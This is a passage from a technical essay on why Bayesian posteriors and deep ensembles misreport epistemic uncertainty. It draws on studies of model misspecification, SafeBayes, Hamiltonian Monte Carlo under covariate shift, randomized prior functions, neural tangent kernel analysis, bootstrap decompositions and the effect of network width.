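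An ensemble of exact posterior samples would therefore agree almost perfectly. With 10,000 observations, it would report an epistemic uncertainty of 0.00001 at x = 0, where the squared error is 0.11, about 11,000 times as large. It would report an aleatoric uncertainty of 0.099 instead of the true 0.01. The identities for shared error hold for any set of predictions, including those from exact posterior samples.

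The total uncertainty is right on average over the inputs but not at each input. The 90% prediction interval runs from about −0.18 to 0.85 at every input because the model assumes equal noise everywhere. This interval contains about 97% of outcomes at x = 0 but about 7% at x = 1 or x = −1, where the outcomes cluster around 1.

The posterior's width can be wrong even as a measure of uncertainty about the closest model. In an example from Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), the model is a normal distribution with unknown mean and a standard deviation fixed at 1. If the actual standard deviation is 3, the average of the data has three times the standard deviation the model implies, and a 95% posterior interval contains the actual mean only about 49% of the time. If the actual standard deviation is below 1, the interval is too wide. In the straight-line problem, the width is correct for the line's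 height at x = 0 and about 19% too small for its slope, which is a minor error compared with the misfit.

*ParetoEnsembles.jl* (Varner, 2026) provides a less artificial case, fitting a model of blood clotting with 34 chemical species. Its ensemble is a collection of parameter settings that fit the data well, not a sample from a posterior. Varner fitted ten of the model's 42 rate constants and held the rest fixed, six of them at values 30% away from the truth. In conditions outside the training data, the predicted peak of thrombin, the main clotting enzyme, was still within 4–6% of the truth, but the prediction intervals covered only 31–48% of the true time course. Misspecification can't explain all of this low coverage, because the intervals around the peak were already too narrow when the fixed constants were right.

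### When the closest model is the right one and the posterior still misses it

In the straight-line problem, the posterior at least finds the best line quickly. Bayesian regression is often thought to tolerate wrong assumptions in this way. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) conclude that a model that wrongly assumes normal noise can still recover the true curve if the class contains it. But in the revised 2017 version of their paper, Grünwald and van Ommen describe an ordinary-looking regression problem in which the posterior fails to do this until it has a lot of data.

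The experiment averaged over linear models with 0 to 50 inputs. The true relationship used only four inputs, each with a coefficient of 0.1, so the class contained the right regression function. The models' only false assumption was that the noise variance was the same for all observations. Each observation had a 50% chance of having all its inputs and its outcome exactly zero. Otherwise, its inputs were random and its noise variance was 1/20. The average noise variance was therefore 1/40, the same as in a control experiment with equal noise.

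In the control experiment, the posterior worked very well. With the noiseless points included, it favored models with far too many inputs. The squared error of its predictions, averaged over the first 100 observations, was about three times that of the best linear model. The posterior was also overconfident, because its actual squared error exceeded the error it predicted. It eventually recovered, but much more slowly than with a correct model.

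The noiseless points lie exactly on the right regression function, but they cause problems when predictions are averaged over models. All inputs are zero at these points, so slopes have no effect and models with very different slopes agree there, though they differ elsewhere. A mixture of such models can therefore give a narrow predictive distribution at the noiseless points and a wide one at the others. This matches how the noise actually behaves, which no single model in the class can do. The mixture thus gets a better log loss than the best single model, and the posterior stays on it because the posterior favors low log loss. The mixture's mean prediction is poor because the slopes of its models are poor.

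This failure differs from the straight line's because the posterior stays spread out over bad models when it should have settled on a good one. Grünwald and van Ommen propose SafeBayes, which weakens the influence of the data by raising each observation's likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1. Setting η to 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and setting it to 0 means the data have no effect. To choose η, the method predicts each observation from the earlier ones and adds up the average log loss of single models drawn from the posterior. Because it scores the models individually, a mixture of bad models can't score well just because their combined prediction is good. In one version of the problem with 100 observations, the method chose η ≈ 0.4. SafeBayes did far better than the ordinary posterior when the model was wrong and about as well when it was right.

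SafeBayes would barely reduce the straight line's overconfidence. Lowering η from 1 widens the posterior by a factor of 1/√η but doesn't change the model it converges to. With η = 0.4 and 10,000 observations, the standard deviation at x = 0 would rise from 0.003 to 0.005, while the error would stay at 0.33. For the standard deviation to match the error, η would have to be about 1/11,000, which would give all 10,000 observations together less weight than a single observation has in standard Bayes.

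It is unclear how often real data cause the slow kind of failure. Grünwald and van Ommen call their wrong-model experiment "evilly chosen" and say its relevance to real data needs further study. The effect was smaller when the easy points also had a little noise.

### Near-exact posteriors for neural networks

The best evidence on how an exact posterior would perform for neural networks comes from the 2021 Hamiltonian Monte Carlo study by Izmailov and colleagues, which served earlier as a reference for deep ensembles. They drew 720 networks from the posterior for CIFAR-10 photographs and compared the average of these networks' predictions with that of a deep ensemble of 50 networks trained in the ordinary way. The posterior samples were more accurate than the deep ensemble on test photographs like the training ones.

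They then corrupted the test photographs in 16 ways, such as adding noise or blur, at five intensities. The ranking reversed, and the posterior samples became the least accurate of all the methods tested. At high intensities, even a single trained network beat them. On the most heavily pixelated images, the samples reached 44% accuracy, compared with 69% for a single network.

Two months later, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) explained why in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, stored as zero. A weight attached to such a pixel multiplies zero in every training example, so the data carry no information about it and its posterior is the same as its prior. Each sampled network therefore has random weights for those pixels. If noise brightens the corners of a test image, those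 weights feed random values into the next layer.

Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights pulls the unused weights towards zero, so a trained network ignores the corners. Deep ensembles consist of such networks, so they share this robustness. The same reasoning applies to any combination of inputs that stays constant in the training data, not just to black pixels. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues confirmed this by adding noise to test digits along directions in which the training digits hardly vary. The noise made the posterior samples less accurate but barely affected the trained network.

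On digits with added fog or altered brightness, the accuracy of posterior samples of a convolutional network under one common prior dropped to chance, while ten ordinarily trained networks stayed above 90%. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues distinguish this sharply from misspecification. The model class contained a good solution, since ordinary training found one, but the posterior had not contracted around it.

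That limits what we can conclude from these experiments about false confidence. They show that an exact posterior need not be accurate under distribution shift. But networks with different random weights on the same corrupted pixels may well disagree, which would raise the reported epistemic uncertainty, as it should. The first study gives some support for this. It measured how often each method was less confident on a random unfamiliar image than on a random CIFAR-10 photograph. When the unfamiliar images were photographs of house numbers, the rate was 0.88 for the posterior samples and 0.85 for the deep ensemble. When they were CIFAR-100 images, which are more similar to CIFAR-10, the rates were about equal, at 0.86 and 0.85.

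Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues also proposed a fix, a prior that keeps first-layer weights small in directions where the training inputs barely vary. It raised accuracy on most corruptions, often to about the level of deep ensembles, but on images with altered contrast the posterior samples still did worse than a single trained network. They also tried sharpening the posterior, the opposite of what SafeBayes does, which helped with noise but made little difference overall.

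They also warned that near-exact posteriors could do badly on very small datasets, where many combinations of inputs happen to stay constant. The oversized variance that Jiménez and colleagues got from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with 100 training points fits that warning. So an exact posterior can be overconfident or underconfident, depending on whether the data have ruled out too many candidates or too few.

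### Uncertainty as expected loss

Part of the problem may be how people interpret the uncertainty estimate. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) defines uncertainty in terms of a decision and a loss function. Someone who accepts a model's probabilities should choose the action with the lowest expected loss under them, and that expected loss is the model's uncertainty. It equals the variance of the predictive distribution for squared error and the entropy for log loss.

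On this account, uncertainty is subjective because the calculation uses the model's probabilities both to choose the action and to work out its expected loss, and never uses the true probabilities of the outcomes. Bickford Smith and colleagues show that the result can serve as an estimate of actual loss if the model is meant to approximate the process that generates the outcomes, but the estimate is not guaranteed to be accurate. They conclude that uncertainty alone is not enough to decide whether to trust a model.

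The expected squared error computed from the straight-line model is 0.099 at every input. The actual expected squared error is 0.01 at x = ±0.58, where the line crosses the curve, 0.12 at x = 0 and 0.45 at x = ±1, but it averages exactly 0.099 over the training inputs. Grünwald and van Ommen prove that the best linear model always has this property, which they call reliability. It holds only while the input distribution stays the same. If the model were used mainly near x = 1, its squared error would be more than four times the predicted value.

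Bickford Smith and colleagues similarly define reducible uncertainty as the amount by which a given learning method's uncertainty would fall, on average, if it received more and more data. After 10,000 observations, further data of the same kind would barely reduce the uncertainty of a straight-line model. A reported epistemic uncertainty near zero is therefore correct by this definition, but it is a mistake to read it as a measure of how far the model is from the truth.

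The definition depends on which data come next, because if the model class is misspecified, the choice of new inputs affects the final fit. If all further observations had inputs between −0.1 and 0.1, enough of them would lower the line to a height of about 0.003 at x = 0 and the noise estimate to about 0.1. The uncertainty was therefore reducible after all, but a posterior standard deviation of 0.003 gives no reason to collect the data that would reduce it.

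Mutual information, the usual measure for classifiers, can also be a poor estimate of reducible uncertainty even when the model class is right. Bickford Smith and colleagues tested it on simple models that allow exact computation and are sure to recover the truth with enough data. With few observations, the estimate was often far from the reduction in uncertainty that followed, because it relies on the model's forecast of future data. They note that in some earlier published results, treating all predictive entropy as reducible would have been more accurate. They think the measure still works in active learning because it tracks how much the next few labels will narrow down the parameters.

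Jiménez and colleagues share the opposing view that epistemic uncertainty should mean reducible error, including error that only a better model can remove. This definition fits what people want from the number. For example, an engineer deciding whether to hand a case to a person cares about the probable error, whatever its source. In the straight-line problem, adding an x² term would remove nine tenths of the uncertainty labeled "aleatoric".

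The model and its training inputs do not determine the quantity in that definition. Any number calculated from the posterior alone assumes that the model class is good enough. The subjective reading therefore correctly describes what an ensemble computes, but calling the failure a misreading does not give the engineer that quantity. Both views lead to the same practice of checking predictions against actual outcomes, either by testing on held-out data or by training a second model to predict the error directly.

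### Adding more hypotheses

The standard response to misspecification is to widen the model class until it contains the truth. In the straight-line problem, the prior can be extended to cover parabolas without knowing in advance that the relationship is curved. The evidence for parabolas over straight lines then grows by 1.15 nats per observation on average, a factor of about three, so the posterior soon gives straight lines almost no probability. With 10,000 observations, it predicts a value close to 0 at x = 0, with a standard deviation of 0.0015, and estimates the noise at 0.1.

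This works if someone thinks of the right alternative. A wider class that still excludes the truth can make things worse. When Grünwald and van Ommen raised the maximum number of inputs from 50 to 100, the posterior needed far more data to recover. With a correct noise model, the extra inputs did no harm. They point out that, in general, a posterior is guaranteed to concentrate as fast as it would under a correct model only if the class contains every mixture of its own members. For ordinary regression, that would mean allowing mixtures of any number of normal distributions, which is impractical.

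In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for work on deep learning, takes the reply close to its limit. He wants an AI system that avoids confidently wrong predictions about the harm its actions could do. Its hypotheses would be computer programs of any size, with a prior that halves for each extra bit of length. The system would reject an action if any hypothesis consistent with the data gave a high enough probability of serious harm.

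This rule is more cautious than averaging. If 99 hypotheses predict no harm and one predicts a catastrophe, the average may look acceptable, but that one hypothesis is enough to block the action. Misspecification also largely disappears in principle, since programs can express any computable theory. For practical purposes, Bengio claims only that the hypothesis class would include the best explanation a human could conceive, and assumes that the data are not consistently false.

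No computer can go through all programs, so Bengio would train a large neural network to approximate the posterior. That brings back approximation error, which Bengio divides into three kinds. More training can correct slightly wrong probabilities. Including false hypotheses mainly makes the system too cautious. The "really serious danger" is missing a hypothesis, which happens when the network gives almost no probability to one whose true posterior probability is high.

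Such a gap is hard to detect using the network itself. A program can test each hypothesis sampled from the network against the data and expose false ones, but the samples will almost never include a hypothesis the network has missed. The remaining hypotheses may agree that an action is safe, and drawing more of them from the same network would only repeat the agreement. Bengio notes that more computation could in principle drive the network's training error to zero, but measuring that error for a hypothesis requires considering the hypothesis first.

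To find missing hypotheses, Bengio suggests drawing some from a second, more exploratory generator. He also suggests having the system consider every theory in the scientific literature and discard those that conflict with the data. If this worked, the system would predict any harm that a plausible human theory predicts, and the hypotheses still missing would be ones that people had missed too. That would be a considerable improvement on a single trained network. It would help least with new kinds of harm, because the literature has no theory of them and the exploratory generator would have to find one on its own.

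## Why networks trained from different seeds are not posterior samples

Training networks from different seeds samples the outcomes that one training procedure can produce on one dataset, whereas posterior sampling draws models according to their posterior probabilities. The two distributions can match, but nothing in ordinary training makes them match. An ensemble can therefore report too little or too much epistemic uncertainty even when the model class is right and the exact posterior would be reliable.

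### A hidden bit that the training data never reveal

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example that can be worked out by hand. An input X is either 0 or 1, and a fair coin toss sets a hidden bit J. At X = 0, every label is a fresh coin toss, independent of J. At X = 1, the label equals J. All the training data lie at X = 0, and the task is to predict the label at X = 1.

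Any sequence of labels at X = 0 is equally probable whether J is 0 or 1, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds at one to one however many of these labels we observe. The correct prediction at X = 1 is therefore 0.5, with a total uncertainty of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Someone who knew J would have no uncertainty about the label there, so the aleatoric part is zero and all 0.693 nats are epistemic. A single label from X = 1 would reduce the epistemic uncertainty to zero.

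In a noisy version, the label at X = 1 matches J only 90% of the time. The total uncertainty is still 0.693 nats, of which 0.325 are aleatoric and 0.368 epistemic. The epistemic part again stays fixed as we collect more data from X = 0. Labels from X = 1 reduce it quickly, and Young's bound implies that ten of them would leave at most 0.006 nats.

The example still holds if a little of the data comes from X = 1. If one training example in 10,000 did, the epistemic part would vanish as the dataset grew, but at least a quarter of it would remain until the dataset had about 7,800 examples.

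Young uses the example to show that two common definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict. In the noiseless version, all the uncertainty is epistemic if the term means the mutual information between the prediction and the unknown J, but none of it is if the term means the part that more training data would remove. Young proposes separating uncertainty that more data of the same kind would reduce from uncertainty that only data from elsewhere would reduce. A team that responds to a high epistemic estimate by collecting more of the same data would waste its budget if the uncertainty is of the second kind.

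More of the same data can even increase the epistemic part. Young derives an exact expression for how much a new observation Z reduces it on average, where Y is the label to be predicted and everything is conditional on the data already collected:

reduction = I(J; Z) − I(J; Z | Y)

The first term is the information that Z gives about J, and the second is the information that Z would give about J if Y were already known. When data from the usual source carry no information about J, the first term is zero, so the reduction cannot be positive.

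In the example with the hidden bit, both terms are zero. In another example, two candidate functions behave identically for inputs between −3 and 3 but have different amplitudes outside that range. At an input of 4, the epistemic part rose from 0.0115 nats with 2 training points to 0.0145 with 32. The extra points made each candidate's prediction at 4 more precise, so the two predictions were easier to tell apart.

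This gives a one-sided test. If the epistemic part falls significantly as the dataset grows, the usual data must contain some information about what is unknown. Young's test rejected the hypothesis of uninformative data in all ten runs with informative data and in none of the ten without it. The test requires a reliable value for the epistemic part. Young could compute one because the candidates were known, but an ensemble's disagreement cannot provide it.

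### Why well-trained members converge on the same prediction

Young's first result about ensembles concerns models trained across many datasets. Each training example is a small dataset and a question about it, and the model learns to turn datasets into predictions. Models that learn a new task from examples in their input are of this kind.

In the hidden-bit problem, each training example starts with a new J. The model receives some coin tosses from X = 0 and has to predict a label from X = 1. The tosses don't help predict the label, which is 1 in half of all examples. Predicting 0.5 gives the lowest average log loss, 0.693 nats, compared with 0.714 for predicting 0.6. A model that trains successfully will therefore learn to predict 0.5 from any seed.

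Young proves this more generally. If the best possible prediction is unique and in the model class, and training approaches it as computation increases, then any standard measure of disagreement between ensemble members goes to zero. The true epistemic uncertainty does not change, because it depends only on the problem.

In the noisy version, each member of an ensemble of posterior samples would draw a value of J from the posterior and predict as if that value were correct. Half the members would give label 1 a probability of 0.9, and the other half would give it 0.1. Their average prediction would be 0.5, with an entropy of 0.693 nats, while each member's prediction would have an entropy of 0.325 nats. The difference, 0.368 nats, is the correct epistemic uncertainty. But each member would have an average log loss of 1.20 nats, far worse than the 0.693 nats from predicting 0.5. Training to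 minimise log loss therefore removes the differences between members that would make the ensemble's estimate correct.

To test this, Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on the noisy version, with 12 coin tosses as input. After 10 training steps, the reported epistemic uncertainty averaged 0.231 nats over ten repeats. After 30,000 steps it was 0.00035, about a thousandth of the true value of 0.368. The early value was closer to the truth only by accident, because it came from differences between the networks' random initial weights.

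Each of these members predicts a probability close to 0.5, so none is confidently wrong. That prediction is well calibrated and is the best forecast possible from the data. The failure is the same as in case C of the cat and dog example, so a system that uses epistemic uncertainty to decide where to collect data would never collect the label at X = 1.

The result also limits the argument of Wilson and Izmailov. The ensemble's average is almost exactly right here, as they would expect, but its spread is too small by a factor of about 1,000 because the ensemble collapses onto a single model while the posterior does not.

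A standard deep ensemble trains on one dataset, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. If all of that data were at X = 0, it would provide no information about the right prediction at X = 1, and the members' predictions there would depend on their initial weights and on how they generalise. Young analyses this opposite situation in a linear model.

### When the data leave some directions free

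Suppose a model with two weights predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is trained on a single example with inputs (1, 1) and label 2. Any two weights that sum to 2 fit the example perfectly. Because both inputs are 1, gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, so their difference never changes. If the weights start at 0.3 and −0.1, training adds 0.9 to each and stops at 1.2 and 0.8, which sum to 2 and still differ by 0.4.

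At the new input (1, 0), the prediction is w₁, which is 1.2 for this member. Other members have different initial weights, so their predictions differ. If the initial weights are independent with mean 0 and standard deviation α, the predictions have mean 1 and variance α²/2.

The general formula for a linear model with more weights than training examples has the same form. Young assumes noiseless labels and training that runs until the fit is perfect. The ensemble's variance at an input x is then

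ensemble variance = α² ‖Px‖²

where Px is the part of x that is perpendicular to all the training inputs. The data determine the prediction along the other directions, and along these free ones the members keep their initial values.

If the prior on the weights is also normal with mean 0, but with standard deviation τ, the exact posterior variance is τ² ‖Px‖². The ensemble's variance depends on x in the same way but is (α/τ)² times the posterior's, so the two are equal only when the initialisation scale α equals the prior scale τ. Engineers usually choose the initialisation scale to make training work well, which gives no reason to expect it to match anyone's prior beliefs about the weights.

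With τ = 1 in the example with two weights, the posterior variance at (1, 0) is 0.5, whereas an ensemble reports 0.005 with α = 0.1 and 4.5 with α = 3. Suppose the true weights are 2 and 0, which fit the training example. The correct prediction at (1, 0) is then 2, but the ensemble's average prediction is 1, so its squared error is 1. That error is unremarkable under the posterior, but it is 200 times the variance reported by the ensemble with α = 0.1, whose members are confident and wrong, unlike the networks that predicted 0.5.

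Young checked the formula with 60 weights, 20 training examples and ensembles of 256 members, varying α from about 0.03 to 10 with τ fixed at 1. The measured variances differed from the formula's values by a median of 1.9%. The formula's values range from a thousandth of the posterior variance at the lowest α to 100 times the posterior variance at the highest.

Ordinary training often includes a penalty on large weights, which would make the ensemble's spread a worse estimate of the posterior variance in this model. With even a slight penalty, only one pair of weights, close to 1 and 1, is best. Every member would eventually reach it, so the spread would be zero while the posterior variance stayed at about 0.5. The penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior, as Wilson and Izmailov point out, but each member finds only the peak of the resulting posterior and gives no information about its width.

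Wilson and Izmailov concede that deep ensembles often approximate the posterior poorly when it has only one peak. They reply that a neural network's posterior has many more peaks than retraining will find, so members can differ by reaching different ones. They also recommend MultiSWAG, which puts a Gaussian around each member's solution to add the missing variation within each peak. This is a fair objection to applying the linear result directly to neural networks. But the optimiser still determines which peaks the members reach and how often, and those frequencies need not match the peaks' posterior probabilities.

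### Turning trained models into posterior samples

In a linear model, training can produce exact posterior samples if each member gets the right kind of randomness. Researchers call this approach sample-then-optimise. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a version for labels with normal noise of variance σ² and a normal prior on the weights with variance λ. For each member, add fresh noise of variance σ² to every label yᵢ to get ỹᵢ, and draw a set of weights θ̃ from the prior. Then find the weights θ that minimise

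Σ (ỹᵢ − f(xᵢ; θ))² + (σ²/λ) ‖θ − θ̃‖²

The first term fits each member to the noisy labels. The second pulls that member's weights towards its own draw from the prior, whereas an ordinary penalty pulls every member's weights towards zero.

The simplest case has one weight θ, one example with input 1 and label y, and both variances equal to 1. The exact posterior has mean y/2 and variance 0.5. The table shows what happens when some of the randomness is missing.

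| What differs between members | Where training ends | Variance between members |
|---|---|---|
| Label noise and prior draw | (ỹ + θ̃)/2 | 0.5 |
| Label noise only | ỹ/2 | 0.25 |
| Prior draw only | (y + θ̃)/2 | 0.25 |
| Seed only | y/2 | 0 |

Getting the posterior variance requires both sources of randomness. A deep ensemble with an ordinary weight penalty corresponds to the last row. Its members start from different initial weights, but in this model the initial weights have no effect on the final ones.

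The result is exact only for linear models with normal noise and a normal prior. For neural networks, Osband and colleagues recommend a variant in which each member is the sum of a trainable network and a fixed random one, which they call a randomised prior function. Training adjusts the trainable network so that the sum fits the data. Near the training data, the trainable network compensates for the random one, so the members agree. Elsewhere, nothing in training specifically makes it compensate, so the members tend to differ.

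In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. If the agent has never received a reward, every training target is zero. An ensemble may then predict zero everywhere, including in situations the agent has never encountered. The members agree because nothing in the data or the training makes them differ, so their predictions give the agent no incentive to explore.

In one test, Osband and colleagues gave ensembles of 20 networks a task with N steps, for N from 5 to 60. The agent got a reward only if it made the right move at every step, and each right move carried a small penalty. Exploring by random moves takes on the order of 2^N attempts. Only the ensembles with prior functions solved the large problems, and their learning time grew roughly as N³.

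Pulling each network's weights towards its random initial values, as in the formula above, worked much less well. Osband and colleagues suggest that in a large network a penalty on the weights has little control over the outputs. These tests show that the standard ensembles had too little useful variation for exploration, but not that the variation from prior functions matched a posterior's in size.

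### What happens in very wide networks

The linear results carry over to neural networks whose layers are extremely wide. The wider a network is, the less each weight changes during training, and the closer the network's output is to a linear function of those changes. According to *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022), the gap between a network and its linear approximation is at most proportional to 1/√h, where h is the width.

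He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, use this theory to work out what a deep ensemble's spread consists of. (Lakshminarayanan also led the paper that introduced deep ensembles.) Let f₀ be the random function that a network computes before training. With squared-error loss and an infinitely wide network, the function after training is

f(x) = A(x) y + [f₀(x) − A(x) f₀(X)]

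Here X stands for the training inputs, y for their labels, and A(x) for a set of coefficients that extrapolate from the training inputs to x. A(x) is the same for every seed, so the first term is the same for every member, and all of the ensemble's spread comes from the initial functions. The bracket is what remains of the initial function after training has corrected it at the training inputs. It is zero at those inputs and usually grows with distance from them.

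The members would be exact posterior samples if their initial functions varied as A(x) implies. A kernel is a formula for how strongly a random function's values at two inputs vary together. The kernel that determines A(x) differs from the kernel of the initial functions because it includes an extra contribution from training the layers before the last. The trained networks therefore do not follow the posterior for either kernel.

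He and colleagues supply the missing variation by adding a fixed random function to each member. In the infinite-width limit, the members then become exact posterior samples, with the second kernel as the prior. Training only the last layer also gives exact samples, with the first kernel as the prior. This is another case of sample-then-optimise, which He and colleagues credit to Matthews and others.

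The uncorrected ensemble's variance provably lies between the variances of these two posteriors, so it is too narrow under one prior and too wide under the other. Whether a deep ensemble understates the posterior's spread therefore depends on the prior. The correction leaves the average prediction unchanged in this limit, so it can make an ensemble less confident about an error but cannot remove the error.

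The added variance helped in some experiments. In one, ensembles were trained on 700,000 records of flights from early 2008 and tested on later flights. The corrected ensembles did slightly worse when the test flights resembled the training flights and better as the differences grew. In another, ensembles were trained on handwritten digits and tested on a mixture of digits and letters, with every answer to a letter counted as an error. Among predictions with at least 60% confidence, the corrected ensembles had an error rate more than 15% lower than the alternatives, but they made slightly more mistakes on the digits. There was no clear difference when the training data were CIFAR-10 photographs and the unfamiliar images were house numbers.

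He et al. note that their theory covers only networks whose weights stay close to their initial values during training. Ordinary networks learn new internal features, which the linear approximation leaves out, so the theory explains where their spread may come from but does not predict its size.

### Variation that comes from the training data

Different seeds also fail to show how much the predictions would change if the training data had been a different sample from the same source. Jiménez and colleagues measured this by splitting the variance of a prediction into two parts:

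total variance = average variance between seeds on one dataset + variance between datasets of the seed-averaged prediction

A deep ensemble estimates only the first part. In the experiment with the rapidly oscillating curve, the total variance across the 200 reference networks was about six times the spread of a ten-member ensemble at 100 training points, and about three times the spread at 500 points (0.013 against 0.004).

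Jiménez and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the missing variation between datasets, because the ensemble's estimates came much closer to the reference when they removed that variation from it. This is probably not the whole explanation, because they also found that the variance between seeds was larger than the variance between datasets at almost every input. An ensemble that captured all of the variance between seeds should have reported more than half of the total, but with 100 points it reported about a sixth.

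Differences in training may account for some of the rest. The reference networks trained for 500 passes through the data, while the ensemble's listed settings suggest 250 passes when there were 100 data points. The ensemble's estimate was also unstable, with a standard deviation of 0.011 across the five runs.

The results on taxi trips are easier to interpret. The reported averages imply a total variance of 0.0129, of which 0.0096 came from seeds and 0.0033 from the data. The deep ensemble's spread was 0.0083, or 86% of the seed variance and 64% of the total. Training each member on a random 60% of the data gave a spread of 0.0082, so it did not recover the missing variance.

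Jain and Bates make a similar comparison in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* and reach a much more favorable conclusion about deep ensembles. They used the bootstrap, which imitates drawing new datasets by randomly reweighting the examples in the existing one, and trained a separate ensemble on each reweighted dataset. They then split the resulting mutual information into a part due to seeds and a part due to reweighting, and compared the seed part with the estimate from an ordinary deep ensemble.

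They did this for four classification tasks. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they trained image networks from scratch. For ISIC, a set of photographs of skin lesions, they trained a small network on features from an existing image model. For AG News, they adapted an existing language model to sort news articles by topic. The ratios in the table are slopes of lines fitted across the test examples.

| Task | Training examples | Members per ensemble | Data part / seed part | Deep ensemble / seed part |
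|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 10 | 0.21 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet | 1.28 million | 4 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| ISIC | 900 | 10 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| AG News | 120,000 | 10 | 0.42 | 0.88 |

Seeds thus account for roughly 65% to 83% of the total, and the deep ensemble captures most of that. Its estimates also rank the test examples in nearly the same order as the seed component, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.96. Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles work well because they measure the largest component of epistemic uncertainty.

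The true contribution of the data may be even smaller than the table suggests. Averaging over a few seeds does not cancel all the differences between them, and the remainder counts as variation between datasets. If mutual information behaves like a variance, which it does when the differences are small, the remainder adds about 1/M to the first ratio for ensembles of M members. For ImageNet, with four members, that would be about 0.25, half of the reported 0.50.

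The two groups' measurements therefore largely agree. Both find that seeds contribute more variance than the data sample does, and that a deep ensemble doesn't capture the variance from the data sample. On the taxi data, the ratio of data variance to seed variance is 0.34, within the range of Jain and Bates's four tasks. But Jiménez and colleagues also count bias as epistemic uncertainty, whereas Jain and Bates assume that the model is well specified and count only variance.

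The assumptions behind Jain and Bates's theorem weaken the link they draw between deep ensembles and the posterior. They prove that the bootstrap estimate approaches the true mutual information as the dataset grows, assuming that only one parameter setting is correct and that training comes very close to the best fit for each reweighted dataset. Under those conditions, all seeds would lead to nearly the same network, and almost all of the bootstrap estimate would come from reweighting the data. In the experiments, most of it came from seeds, so the networks did not meet the conditions. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that the part from seeds matches the posterior's spread in size. Jain and Bates acknowledge that correct specification and a unique solution are doubtful assumptions for neural networks.

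Seeds can contribute most of the variance in a single network's prediction but not in the ensemble's average. If S is the variance from seeds and R is the variance from the data sample, the earlier formula for correlated errors gives the average of M members a variance of R + S/M. If we again treat mutual information as a variance and use the AG News ratio of R/S = 0.42, the variance for ten members is about 0.52S, of which 0.42S is due to the data.

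Jain and Bates suggest that training a bigger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting more data. That is reasonable advice for someone with a single network, but going from ten networks to twenty would reduce the variance only from 0.52S to 0.47S, while more data could reduce the larger component of the variance.

By the same calculation, the expected spread of those ten members is about 0.9S, which is more than the 0.52S variance of their average prediction. When seeds matter this much, leaving out the data part of the variance does not by itself make the reported uncertainty too low for that average prediction. Leaving it out does make the uncertainty too low when S is small compared with R, as in a linear model with a weight penalty, where S is zero and all the variance comes from the data. In networks like those Jain and Bates tested, an error far larger than the spread is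 more likely to come from bias, which neither new seeds nor reweighted data would reveal.

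## How model size and shared training reduce disagreement

Ensembles of large networks usually report less epistemic uncertainty than ensembles of small ones, even though a network with more parameters can fit the same training data in more ways, which should leave the posterior more spread out. Members that share part of their training also disagree less than members trained separately, and sharing is common because training a large model several times takes a lot of compute.

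### Wider networks disagree less

In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) varied the size of the networks and the training set. They trained ensembles of ten networks with two hidden layers on MNIST digits or CIFAR-10 photographs, and repeated the tests with Monte Carlo dropout.

On MNIST, more training data lowered the mutual information, as expected, but so did widening the networks while keeping the training set fixed. On CIFAR-10, wide networks trained on few images should have shown the most epistemic uncertainty, but they showed very little. This is the "hole" in the paper's title. Accuracy did not drop as the networks grew, so a failure to train does not explain the low uncertainty.

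In another test, Fellaji and Pennerath trained ensembles of ten ResNet-18s, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes. Below about a thousand images, ensembles trained on less data reported less uncertainty. They also reported about the same uncertainty for images they got wrong as for images they got right.

Low uncertainty would matter less if unfamiliar inputs still got higher values than familiar ones. A standard check is the AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, where 0.5 is chance. At every network width, ensembles trained on digits reported more uncertainty on average for pictures of clothing than for digits, although the gap shrank as the networks grew. For ensembles trained on CIFAR-10, the unfamiliar inputs were photographs of house numbers. Wide networks trained on plenty of data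 distinguished these well, but wide networks trained on little data scored below 0.5, as did narrow networks trained on plenty of data. Fellaji and Pennerath could not explain the result for narrow networks.

Kirsch repeated the MNIST experiment with ten-member ensembles at seven widths. The narrowest networks had hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. The table shows four of the widths.

| Width | Accuracy on digits | Mutual information on digits | Mutual information on clothing | AUROC |
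|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 98.0% | 0.040 | 0.228 | 0.824 |
| ×8 | 98.5% | 0.018 | 0.162 | 0.842 |
| ×32 | 98.7% | 0.011 | 0.110 | 0.847 |
| ×128 | 98.5% | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.848 |

Detection of unfamiliar images improved slightly even though disagreement fell. The AUROC depends only on how the images rank, and disagreement fell by a factor of about four on digits but only about two on clothing. However, a fixed threshold of 0.15 would flag the average clothing image as unfamiliar with the narrowest networks but not with the widest. Engineers therefore need to choose a new threshold whenever they change the network size.

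### Whether a wide network averages internally

Kirsch's explanation starts from ensembles of ensembles. Suppose we sort the members into groups, average the predictions within each group, and measure how much the group averages disagree. If a single member's prediction has variance v across seeds, the average of M independent members has variance v/M. With large enough groups, every group average is close to the average over all possible seeds, so the groups agree. The members vary as much as before, but comparing group averages misses the variation within each group.

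Kirsch demonstrated this with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10, sorted into 24 groups of one, then 12 groups of two, and so on up to two groups of 12. The networks were the same each time, so the overall average prediction did not change. As the groups grew, the reported disagreement between them on photographs of house numbers shrank towards zero, and detection of those photographs slowly got worse. If mutual information behaved exactly like a variance, it would fall from 0.96v to 0.04v between the two extremes, where v is the variance between individual networks. Comparing two groups instead of 24 accounts for about a factor of two of that fall, and averaging within groups accounts for the rest.

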